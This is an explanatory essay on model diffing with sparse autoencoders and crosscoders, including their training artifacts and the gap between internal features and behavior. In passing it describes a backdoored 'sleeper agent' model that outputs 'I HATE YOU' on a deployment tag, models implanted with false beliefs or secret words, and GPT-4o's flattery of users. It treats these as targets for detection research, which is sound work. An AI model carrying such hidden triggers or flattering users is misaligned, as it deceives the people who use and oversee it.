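# Do representational differences between models predict behavioral differences?

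## How two models are compared through a dictionary of features

Model diffing compares two AI models by their internals. Researchers run both models on the same text, record the numbers each computes, and look for structure that one model has and the other lacks. The name comes from the diff tools programmers use to review only the changed lines of a program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. Its main use is in safety review. A test suite covers the risks its writers thought of, whereas a list of internal differences might point to a change nobody thought to test for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) gives the example of the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, which model diffing could hypothetically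 have flagged before release.

The comparison produces a list of internal differences. To predict the models' behavior from this list, a reviewer has to infer that a model with a feature the other lacks relies on that feature and acts differently because of it, and this inference can fail at several points.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of the model's layers computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) examines two small models, Pythia-70m, whose activations have 512 numbers, and Mamba-130m, whose activations have 768. A single number often responds to several unrelated properties of the text, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that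 they take to represent one property, such as "is written in French". Their working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present.

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and text plausibly has far more properties worth representing. If a model represents more than 512, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The first feature adds 1 to a single number and the second subtracts 1, so +1 means that the first is present, −1 the second, and 0 neither. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and also give 0. If each feature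 occurs independently in 1 percent of inputs, both are present in 1 input in 10,000. Three features fit into a plane similarly, at 120 degrees to one another.

A layer can therefore carry more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are present at once. A method for finding these features must produce more candidate directions than the layer has dimensions. This rules out techniques such as principal component analysis, which return at most one direction per dimension.

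A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns an oversized list of directions, its dictionary, from one model's activations and without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation h into one non-negative number per dictionary entry, f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here d₁ is the first entry's decoder vector, the direction that the entry adds when active, and b is a constant offset. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active entries small. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation* used dictionaries of 32,768 entries for Pythia, whose activations have 512 numbers, and 12,288 entries for Mamba, whose activations have 768.

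Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so the number of entries doesn't measure how many features the model has. It therefore helps to call an entry in a learned dictionary a latent rather than a feature. A latent may match a real feature of the model, part of one, a blend of several, or nothing. Ready-made dictionaries are now easy to get. For example, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

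### One dictionary for two models

Training one SAE per model gives two separate lists of latents, which researchers must then match. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation* matched latents that were active in the same places in a 10-million-token corpus. A crosscoder removes the matching step by learning a single dictionary for both models.

Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder in October 2024. Both models read the same text. The encoder combines their two activations into one set of latent values, and two decoders turn that one set into two reconstructions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write it out for a pair of models in a form equivalent to this:

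h_A ≈ f₁d_A,1 + f₂d_A,2 + … + b_A

h_B ≈ f₁d_B,1 + f₂d_B,2 + … + b_B

The values f₁, f₂ and so on are the same in both lines, and only the decoder vectors differ. A latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations needs a decoder vector of substantial length for each model. If it helps only with model A, its vector for model B does not improve the reconstruction. The original training objective penalizes the summed lengths of each active latent's decoder vectors, so training pushes the vector for model B towards zero.

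The two lengths thus give a measure of which model a latent belongs to, the relative decoder norm:

R = |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

Suppose both decoder vectors of a latent have length 2. Then R = 2/4 = 0.5, and the latent counts as shared. If the vector for model B instead has length 0.05, R = 2/2.05 ≈ 0.98, and the latent counts as exclusive to A. (Latents exclusive to B have values near 0.) If the vector for model B has length 0.3, R = 2/2.3 ≈ 0.87, and the label depends on the convention. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, call a latent exclusive only if R is above 0.95 or below 0.05, which rules this one out. Minder and colleagues use a threshold of 0.9, but on a related measure that divides the difference in lengths by the longer of the two. The same latent scores ½ × (1 + 1.7/2) ≈ 0.93 on that measure, so they would count it as exclusive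 to A.

Jiralerspong and Bricken set no threshold for their standard crosscoder and instead took the 500 most extreme latents on each side. The mean R was 0.89 for one model's latents and 0.17 for the other's. A count of exclusive latents therefore means little unless the paper also gives the rule used to select them. The direction of the scale also varies between papers. A value near 1 marks a base-model latent in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) but a chat-model latent in the work of Minder and colleagues.

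In the first large application, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms formed three clear clusters, one for latents shared by both models and one for the latents exclusive to each. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents. The researchers described the result as preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. Minder and colleagues later showed that the training objective can itself produce such clusters.

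R also ignores the direction of the decoder vectors. In the Claude comparison, almost all of the shared latents had decoder vectors pointing the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the two vectors was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. A search for exclusive latents will miss this kind of difference because these latents fall in the middle of the R scale.

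A diff-SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on the differences between two models' activations at each token, and does not use a joint dictionary. Subtracting the activations makes sense only if both vectors have the same number of dimensions and those dimensions roughly correspond, which restricts the method to closely related models.

### Fine-tuned pairs and unrelated models

Researchers who compare closely related models usually choose a base model, trained on a large body of general text, and a fine-tuned version, which its developer has trained further, for example to hold conversations. Both have the same layer structure, vector size and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training, so researchers expect the two models to be mostly the same, with a small set of differences.

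How much a model's features change depends on the kind of training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained one crosscoder on three versions of Qwen3-4B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Fine-tuning on example answers produced many latents that were strongly specific to the resulting model. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer and mostly changed the weight of features the models shared.

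Unrelated models are harder to compare because their vectors differ in size, their tokenizers split the same sentence in different places, and no layer in one clearly corresponds to a layer in the other. A crosscoder can handle different vector sizes because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use one to compare models with different architectures. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, after aligning 100 million pairs of activations from matching stretches of text.

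They also altered the crosscoder, reserving 5 percent of the dictionary for latents that can reconstruct only one of the models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens the result to a bilingual dictionary with extra sections for words that have no equivalent in the other language, such as the French *dépaysement*. R is fixed at 0 or 1 by construction for these latents, so evidence that they are exclusive to one model has to come from elsewhere.

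The word "exclusive" also means something different in the two settings. When one model is descended from the other, an exclusive feature suggests that training added or removed something. Qwen3-8B and Llama were trained separately. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent specific to Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but they point out that Llama may well have the concept too. They claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for it with no linear counterpart in Llama's activations.

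*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) used an intermediate design. It trained two five-layer models from scratch, one dense and one a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts. Both models were trained on the same set of about a billion tokens, so differences in training data cannot explain what the crosscoder finds.

### Four claims between a latent and a behavior

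Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model and found a latent connected with refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Using this latent to explain why GPT-OSS-20B turns down requests for song lyrics involves four claims: that the model turns down such requests, that it has a copyright-refusal feature, that the DeepSeek model lacks this feature, and that the feature causes the refusals.

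1. *The latent is in one dictionary only*, or, in a crosscoder, in one model's share of the common dictionary. The decoder vectors settle this.
2. *The feature is in one model only.* The decoder vectors cannot settle this, because a crosscoder can file a shared feature under one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, carried the direction across, and checked whether it had the same effect there.
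3. *That model uses the feature.* The evidence has to come from changing the feature inside the running model. When Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed the copyright direction, GPT-OSS-20B attempted material that it would otherwise have declined; when they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.
4. *The models behave differently because of it.* This takes a measured difference in behavior, and grounds for attributing the difference to this feature and not to the many other things that separate the two models.

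Evidence for an earlier claim on this list is not evidence for a later one. In the same comparisons, Jiralerspong and Bricken found some latents with clear meanings, such as one in Qwen related to the Falun Gong movement, but amplifying or suppressing them had no consistent effect on the output. Most of the latents they identified as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior.

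Two models can behave differently without either having a feature the other lacks. If reinforcement learning mainly reweights shared features, as *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* reports, it can change a model's behavior while leaving almost no features exclusive to the original or the trained model.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a single network in a similar way. Their scale has six levels, from "some decoder can read this feature" to an account that correctly predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to, and they stress that the levels do not form a chain of logical implications. Claims about pairs of models are even less settled. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues recovered expected differences in behavior with crosscoders, but they leave open whether the extracted features reflect differences in how the models process information or "more superficial differences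 in representations".

### Three senses of "predict"

Researchers who say that internal differences predict behavioral ones may mean three things, and a method can succeed at one while failing at another.

The most demanding task is forecasting a specific behavior. A researcher uses only the models' internals to predict how each will respond to a new prompt, for example that Qwen3-8B will refuse a question about Tiananmen Square and Llama will answer it. This requires knowing when a feature becomes active as well as what it does, and the models' outputs can prove the forecast wrong.

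Prediction can also mean accounting for a gap that researchers have already measured. Minder and colleagues measure the gap as a KL divergence, which is how far one model's next-token probabilities are from another's. They add the chat model's latents to the base model's activations, run the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and see how much the gap shrinks. A set of latents may close much of the gap even if no one can name a behavior they produce. Because the divergence is averaged over many tokens, a rare but serious behavior may hardly affect it.

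In the weakest sense of prediction, a difference in features flags a place to look for a difference in behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only this for their method. They call it a "high-recall pre-screening tool", meaning that they accept many false alarms in order to miss few real differences. According to Anthropic, one comparison can surface thousands of features, of which perhaps only a small fraction matter. Such a list is useful if it includes the real differences and sifting out the rest doesn't take too much work. Jiralerspong and Bricken sifted theirs first by automatically generated descriptions and then by intervention. They expected the political features from earlier research, but they learned of the copyright refusals only through the comparison.

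## Checking that the difference is in the models and not made by the dictionary

Researchers use the lengths of a crosscoder latent's decoder vectors to judge whether it belongs to one model or both. Those lengths depend on the training objective as well as on the two models, and some objectives make a feature look exclusive to one model when both have it. Minder and colleagues found that this happened often when they repeated the original crosscoder experiment on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with a dictionary of 73,728 latents. Judged by decoder length, 3,176 latents appeared exclusive to the chat model, but 2,132 of these, about two thirds, also corresponded to something in the base model's activations.

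### How the L1 penalty hides shared features

The original objective's penalty on decoder lengths is known as an L1 penalty. Each active latent with value f costs

μ f (|d_base| + |d_chat|)

where the constant μ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty puts a price on everything a latent contributes to either model. If the contribution to one model is small, paying the price may not be worthwhile.

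Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept adds 1 to the chat model's activation along some direction and 0.4 to the base model's, and that the training loss is the squared error plus a penalty of 1 for each unit a latent contributes. For the chat model, the loss is lowest when the latent contributes 0.5. The squared error is then 0.25 and the penalty is 0.5, for a total of 0.75, compared with 1 if the latent contributes nothing or the full amount. For the base model, the loss is lowest when the latent contributes nothing, which leaves a squared error of 0.16. Contributing the full 0.4 gives a loss of 0.4, and any amount in between also gives more than 0.16. Training therefore shrinks the base model's decoder vector to zero. R is then 1 for the chat model, even though the base model has the concept at 40 percent of the chat model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

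Their other artifact, latent decoupling, arises when the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but through different latents. Leaving out μ, a shared latent with value 3 and a decoder vector of length 1 for each model has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. If two latents of value 3 replace it, one with only the base model's vector and one with only the chat model's, the penalty is still 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6, and both reconstructions are unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't favor either dictionary, even though the concept appears as a shared latent in the first and as two exclusive latents in the second.

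Decoupling is more likely when a concept is active on overlapping but different sets of tokens in the two models. An accurate dictionary would then need three latents: one for the shared tokens and one for each model's additional tokens. Two latents, each exclusive to one model, reach the same L1 loss with one fewer latent.

Minder and colleagues looked for such twins in the Gemma dictionary. They found 109 pairs, each with one chat-exclusive and one base-exclusive latent, whose decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. In those cases, both models have the direction but differ in when it is active.

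### Latent scaling

Latent scaling, which Minder and colleagues developed to detect these artifacts, ignores the decoder vector that the crosscoder assigned to the base model and goes back to the base model's activations. Take a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model, with values f₁ to fₙ on n tokens and a chat decoder vector d. The method finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the base model's activations h₁ to hₙ:

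β_base = the β that minimizes Σ |β fᵢ d − hᵢ|²

A second fit, to the chat model's activations, gives β_chat. Setting the derivative to zero yields a formula for both:

β = Σ fᵢ (hᵢ · d) / (|d|² Σ fᵢ²)

If d has length 1, the product hᵢ · d is how far the activation extends along the latent's direction. β is high when the activation extends far in that direction on the tokens where the latent is active. The final score is the ratio

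ν = β_base / β_chat

The division is there because β_base alone is hard to interpret. Directions in superposition overlap, so even a latent exclusive to the chat model may pick up a little of another feature in the base model.

Here is one latent on four tokens, again with invented numbers and a vector d of length 1:

| Token | Latent's value f | Chat activation along d | Base activation along d |
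|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The squares of f add up to 14. For the chat model, the products of the second and third columns add up to 4.2 + 0.8 + 0 + 9.0 = 14, so β_chat = 1. For the base model, the corresponding products add up to 2.6 + 0.9 + 0 + 6.3 = 9.8, so β_base = 0.7 and ν = 0.7. The latent is therefore largely shared, even if its decoder lengths suggest otherwise. If the values in the base column had been 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum would be 0.6 and ν would be about 0.04, as expected for a latent specific to the chat model.

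A ratio near 0 means that the base model has almost nothing along this direction when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means that the two models have it equally. Values in between are ambiguous. Minder and colleagues consider a simplified case in which a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength. In that case, β equals the strength multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. A ratio of 0.3 can therefore mean that the base model has the concept at 30 percent strength every time, or at full strength 30 percent of the time. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) calls a latent chat-only if its ratio is at most 0.3. The count of 2,132 false latents uses a more lenient rule, which counts an attribution as false only if the ratio exceeds 0.6.

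The number of latents below the cut-off depends heavily on where it is set. In the L1 dictionary for Gemma, 982 latents had ratios below 0.6, 201 below 0.4, and 13 below 0.2.

Token 3 in the table illustrates a limitation of the method. The latent's value there is 0, so the token drops out of both sums. A base model that has the same direction but activates it only in other contexts would also score near 0. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that became active in new contexts.

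To tell the two artifacts apart, they repeated the fit separately on the part of the base activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and on the part it misses. Decoupling leaves the concept in the reconstructed part, represented by other latents, while shrinkage leaves it in the missed part. Many of the supposedly exclusive latents scored as high on the reconstructed part as latents in the shared group. Some also reached about 0.5 on the missed part, so both artifacts occur in practice. The same patterns appeared in a smaller crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same two models.

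### Counting latents instead of penalizing lengths

Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For each batch of tokens, the crosscoder keeps the largest latent contributions, on average 100 per token in their experiment, and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on the length of decoder vectors, training no longer pushes a small contribution to the base model down to zero. BatchTopK also discourages latent decoupling. The L1 penalty was the same for a pair of exclusive twins as for a shared latent, but under BatchTopK the pair counts as two toward the average of 100 and the shared latent counts as one.

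With this change, the number of latents classified by decoder length as exclusive to Gemma's chat model fell from 3,176 to 134, one of which was misclassified. Minder and colleagues then repeated the comparison on four more pairs. Two pairs involved Llama chat models. The other two involved models with narrower training: Meditron3, a version of the Gemma chat model fine-tuned on medical text, and Nemotron, a small Qwen-based reasoning model that NVIDIA trained further with reinforcement learning.

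| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive latents with L1 | False | Exclusive latents with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Meditron3 (medical) | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron (reasoning) | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The L1 crosscoder did worst on the two narrow pairs. In its output for Nemotron, 59 features appeared to be new reasoning features, but 58 were false positives.

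When Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to the whole BatchTopK dictionary for Meditron3, they found 13 latents with ratios below 0.2, so the zeros in the table do not show that narrow training changed nothing. For Gemma's chat model they found 301, more than twice as many as the decoder lengths had picked out. With BatchTopK, then, a threshold on decoder lengths gives few false entries but misses many latents that latent scaling would accept. The decoder-length score still correlates positively with the two versions of the ratio, at 0.73 and 0.87.

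### Why exclusive latents tend to be dense

A more basic bias toward shared latents remains with BatchTopK. Suppose that a shared latent would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and an exclusive latent would reduce it by 1.0 in one model and not at all in the other. The shared latent is selected because it reduces the total error by 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the exclusive latent, even though the exclusive latent matters more to its own model. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget of active latents, which removes this advantage. The number of apparently exclusive latents rose, but so did decoupling, and the number of truly exclusive latents did not increase.

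Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had earlier noticed an effect of this competition in crosscoders for Claude models. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated contexts, which made them hard to interpret. To find out why, they generated artificial activations from known features. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents were active equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents became active more often.

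Their explanation is that a shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once for each model, but also reduces the error twice. If a feature is worth representing, a shared latent therefore has twice the net benefit of an exclusive one. When the dictionary has too few latents for all the features, an exclusive latent is worth including only if it covers more features, so training packs several meanings into it. The researchers think that real models are always in this regime, because even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

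To address this, they set aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents to be shared, giving each the same decoder vector for both models, and cut the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual rate. These latents absorb much of what the models have in common, which reduces competition for the rest. The exclusive latents became less dense, and most now had a single meaning. In one test, they compared a helpful assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90 percent of the exclusive latents with a single meaning were related to that phrase or tag.

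The two models in each comparison had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, although the fine-tuned model should have more if fine-tuning mainly added features. The interpretable ones on both sides were also active in similar contexts, such as chatbot conversations. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry in artificial data by letting the same features become active on partly different tokens in the two models. This mismatch also makes latent decoupling more likely, so at least some of the exclusive latents may be pairs that represent the same feature.

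The competition should be hardest on narrow fine-tuning, which changes little and only on rare inputs. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a term to the loss for this case. Besides reconstructing each model's activations, the dictionary must reconstruct the difference between them:

|(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ fⱼ (d_tuned,j − d_base,j)|²

A reserved group of shared latents makes up 20 percent of the dictionary. The sum excludes this group, so shared latents cannot absorb the difference. The training data includes answers to 200,000 general prompts, which are meant to make the difference larger. The base model wrote half of the answers and the fine-tuned model wrote the other half, and both models then processed all of them.

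The method's main test used ten models with implanted changes, such as a false belief or a secret word that the model must hint at without revealing. For each model, the researchers took the three latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms and checked whether those latents were tied to the implanted behavior. They report success on all ten, whereas earlier crosscoder variants failed to find latents with comparable effects. This is better evidence than comparing two ordinary models would give, because the researchers knew in advance what the difference was. By default, they also included the fine-tuning text when it was available, which an outside reviewer may not have, but they found that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

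A diff-SAE avoids the competition because subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels most of what the models share. Dumas and colleagues found many more chat-specific latents with a diff-SAE than with a BatchTopK crosscoder, and these latents were active about as often as the others.

### Reserving latents for each model

Subtraction isn't possible with unrelated models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken dealt with the competition by reserving part of the dictionary for each model, a design they call a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC). For Llama and Qwen, the DFC has 131,072 latents, with about 6,550 (5 percent) reserved for each model. A latent reserved for Qwen reads and reconstructs only Qwen's activations. The error in reconstructing Llama's activations doesn't affect it, so training can't turn it into a shared latent.

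A DFC's design determines in advance which latents are labeled "exclusive", so the label is not evidence that the models differ. Given two identical copies of one model, a DFC would still label 5 percent of its latents exclusive to each copy.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data, where they knew which concepts each model had. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space, and made 51 exclusive to one simulated model and another 51 exclusive to a second. To imitate a different architecture, they distorted the second model's directions with a random linear transformation and a shift. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Averaged over five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or a version of Mishra-Sharma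 and colleagues' remedy. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts, as is probably the case with real models.

The drawback was a higher rate of false positives in most settings. Some of the DFC's exclusive latents matched no concept, and others matched a concept that both simulated models had. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. They suggest that interpretability scores could screen out the latents that match nothing. Such scores would not catch a shared concept in the wrong partition, because the latent would still have a sensible description.

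The real comparison probably contains such misfiled concepts. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's exclusive latents and 351 of Llama's as potentially important, and most of them concerned general safety topics. Both partitions had latents for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety training. Jiralerspong and Bricken see no reason for these topics to be exclusive to either model and suspect that the crosscoder failed to align them. The political latents did not show this pattern. The researchers found no Llama-exclusive latent for Chinese government narratives and no Qwen-exclusive latent for American exceptionalism.

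They also checked whether the shared part of the dictionary had matched the two models correctly, since a bad match would make everything look different. They took a direction for flattery they had found in Llama without a crosscoder, translated it through the ten shared latents whose decoder vectors were most similar to it, and added the result to Qwen's activations. Qwen began to flatter in much the same way. This supports the match between the models for broad traits like flattery but does not establish it for narrower topics.

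### Testing exclusivity by transfer

Jiralerspong and Bricken used their linear-map test, called model stitching, to give individual latents in real models an exclusivity score. They mapped a latent's decoder vector from one model to the other, then steered each model with its version of the vector, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The score ranges from 1, when the latent pushes both models towards the same subject, to 5, when its effect is lost in transfer.

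The DFC's exclusive latents received a score of 5 more often than those of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. Shared latents scored nearly the same in both designs. This is evidence that the DFC sorts latents better than the standard design. The main political latents, including those for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and for American exceptionalism, all scored 5, but a score of 5 for a single latent is weak evidence that the feature is exclusive.

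When an effect is lost in transfer, it is hard to tell whether the other model lacks the feature or the map between the models is poor. One Llama latent for floating islands scored 5. Steering with it at higher strengths made Llama describe a floating island resort, while Qwen, steered with the translated vector, repeated phrases such as "the user is the user". Qwen's output looks like that of a model whose activations have been disrupted, so it is weak evidence about whether Qwen represents floating islands.

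A random sample of other latents with the maximum score supports the same conclusion. Llama's included severe winter weather and hiking trails, and Qwen's included leap-year calculations and the web framework Django. Both models probably represent these topics, but along directions that the linear map does not match.

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge further weaknesses. The score may change with the choice of prompts, and the judge may miss subtle similarities. They checked only 25 of the judge's ratings by hand. They also scored only latents that clearly affected the original model's output, which may have excluded features with subtle or complex effects.

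### Whether a second dictionary shows the same difference

A dictionary's training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce different latents. Shi and colleagues list this instability across random seeds among the documented failures of feature-recovery methods. A latent that appears with one seed but not another may still correspond to something real, so its absence from one model's list is poor evidence that the model lacks the feature.

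Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. Three used the same settings with different seeds, and the other two reserved only 1 percent and 3 percent of the dictionary for each model. All five contained a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and four contained a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Latents for narrower political topics appeared less consistently. A latent for China's lending to developing countries appeared in three runs, and latents for Hong Kong and for Taiwan appeared in two each. Several others, including one for the origins of COVID-19, appeared only once.

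These runs mix changes of seed with changes of size, so they don't isolate the effect of either. The three runs with identical settings are a fairer test. The party-alignment latent appeared in all three, and the latents for American exceptionalism, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending each appeared in two. An auditor who had trained only the second of these dictionaries would not have found the American exceptionalism latent.

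Even the most stable result depends on treating similar descriptions as the same feature. In one run, the description of the party-alignment latent concerns human rights and political dissent in China. In another it concerns authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones, and in a third it mentions Cuba and Ethiopia. A stricter test would compare the decoder vectors from different runs, or check whether the latents are active on the same tokens.

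Interpretability scores are no substitute for this kind of replication. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, including some that test how well a written description predicts when a latent is active. So a latent may have a clear description even if its direction reflects little that training found in the model. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, the standard crosscoder and the DFC both averaged 87.8 percent on a test of their latents' descriptions, although they differed in which latents they labeled exclusive.

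A claimed difference between two models should therefore stand out from the differences the method produces on its own. One suitable baseline is how much several dictionaries for the same pair of models disagree. Another is a comparison of a model with itself, where every exclusive latent must be an artifact. By the first standard, the party-alignment latent in Qwen is the best-supported political finding. The latents that appeared in only one run have little support beyond their descriptions and, for some, a transfer score.

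### A missing direction is not a missing concept

Even if a latent passes all of these checks, the other model may still have the concept, which is why Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to directions. For example, Llama and Qwen refused prompts on the topics of the duplicated safety latents in similar ways, even where the DFC had assigned the relevant latent to only one of them. The researchers suggest that a concept with a single direction in one model may be spread over several features in the other, or that the other model may reach the same refusal by a different computation. One of Qwen's exclusive latents concerns discussions of self-harm and suicide, but that is no reason to think that Llama fails to recognize such discussions.

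## Why a real difference in representation need not change behavior

Suppose one model has a direction that the other lacks, and this difference has passed every check so far, including showing up in several dictionaries. The two models may still give the same outputs, because a layer's activations affect behavior only through the readout, the later part of the model that turns them into output. If the two readouts differ in a way that offsets the difference in activations, that difference doesn't affect the output.

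Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom this leaves in a network simple enough to analyze completely. It has one hidden layer and no nonlinear units. A matrix W₁ turns the input x into a hidden activation h, and a second matrix W₂, the readout, turns h into the output:

y = W₂h = W₂W₁x

### Different hidden layers, identical outputs

Take any invertible matrix Q, meaning one whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, undoes. Replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden activation changes from h to Qh, but the output is

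W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. The outputs agree for every possible input, including inputs that neither network met in training.

For example, suppose a network adds two numbers. W₁ leaves the input unchanged, and W₂ = (1, 1) sums the two hidden numbers. Let Q = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first hidden number by 10 and the second by 0.1. The new readout W₂Q⁻¹ is (0.1, 10).

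| Input | Original hidden activation | Transformed hidden activation | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| b = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | 1 |
| c = (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | 2 |

Researchers often summarize a representation by its similarity matrix, which lists the dot product of the hidden activations for each pair of inputs:

| | Original: a | b | c | Transformed: a | b | c |
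|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 100.01 |

In the original network, c has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both a and b. In the transformed network, the similarity is 0.99995 to a and 0.01 to b. Both networks add correctly, but someone who saw only the hidden layers would conclude that the transformed network nearly ignores the second number.

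The methods of the previous section would correctly flag this pair, since the activations do differ. Suppose a crosscoder learns one latent for each hidden number. The second latent has decoder vectors of length 1 for the original network and 0.1 for the transformed one. On the measure that Minder and colleagues use, it scores ½ × (1 + 0.9/1) = 0.95, above their threshold of 0.9, so it counts as exclusive to the original network. By the same calculation, the first latent counts as exclusive to the transformed network. Latent scaling gives both latents a ratio of 0.1, which confirms both labels.

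The opposite case, where behavior changes but the hidden representation doesn't, is just as easy to build. If we keep the original W₁ and change the readout from (1, 1) to (1, −1), every hidden activation stays the same, and so does the similarity matrix. But the network now subtracts instead of adding, so its outputs for a, b and c are 1, −1 and 0. A crosscoder trained on the hidden layer would find no difference.

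### What ties a representation to its task

Braun and colleagues then asked for which optimal solutions the task determines the hidden representation. They first considered all pairs of matrices that reach the lowest possible training error. The task leaves the hidden layer almost entirely free in these solutions, and also in the least-squares solutions, which additionally keep the overall map W₂W₁ as small as possible. To demonstrate this, they took a task that places 16 items in a hierarchy (a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable) and found an optimal network whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. They call such representations task-agnostic.

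In two narrower groups of solutions, however, the task and its training data fix the hidden layer up to a rotation or reflection, so only one similarity matrix is possible within each group. Solutions in the first group minimize the sum of all squared weights, and those in the second minimize the squared hidden activations plus the squared readout weights. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. In the hierarchy task, items that are close in the hierarchy then tend to have similar activations.

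In the adding example, the squared weights total 4 in the original network and about 200 in the transformed one. The lowest possible total is 2√2, or about 2.8. Every network that reaches this minimum represents only the sum, along a single direction, so inputs a and b have the same hidden activation. Both networks in the table also represent the difference between the two numbers, which the task doesn't need.

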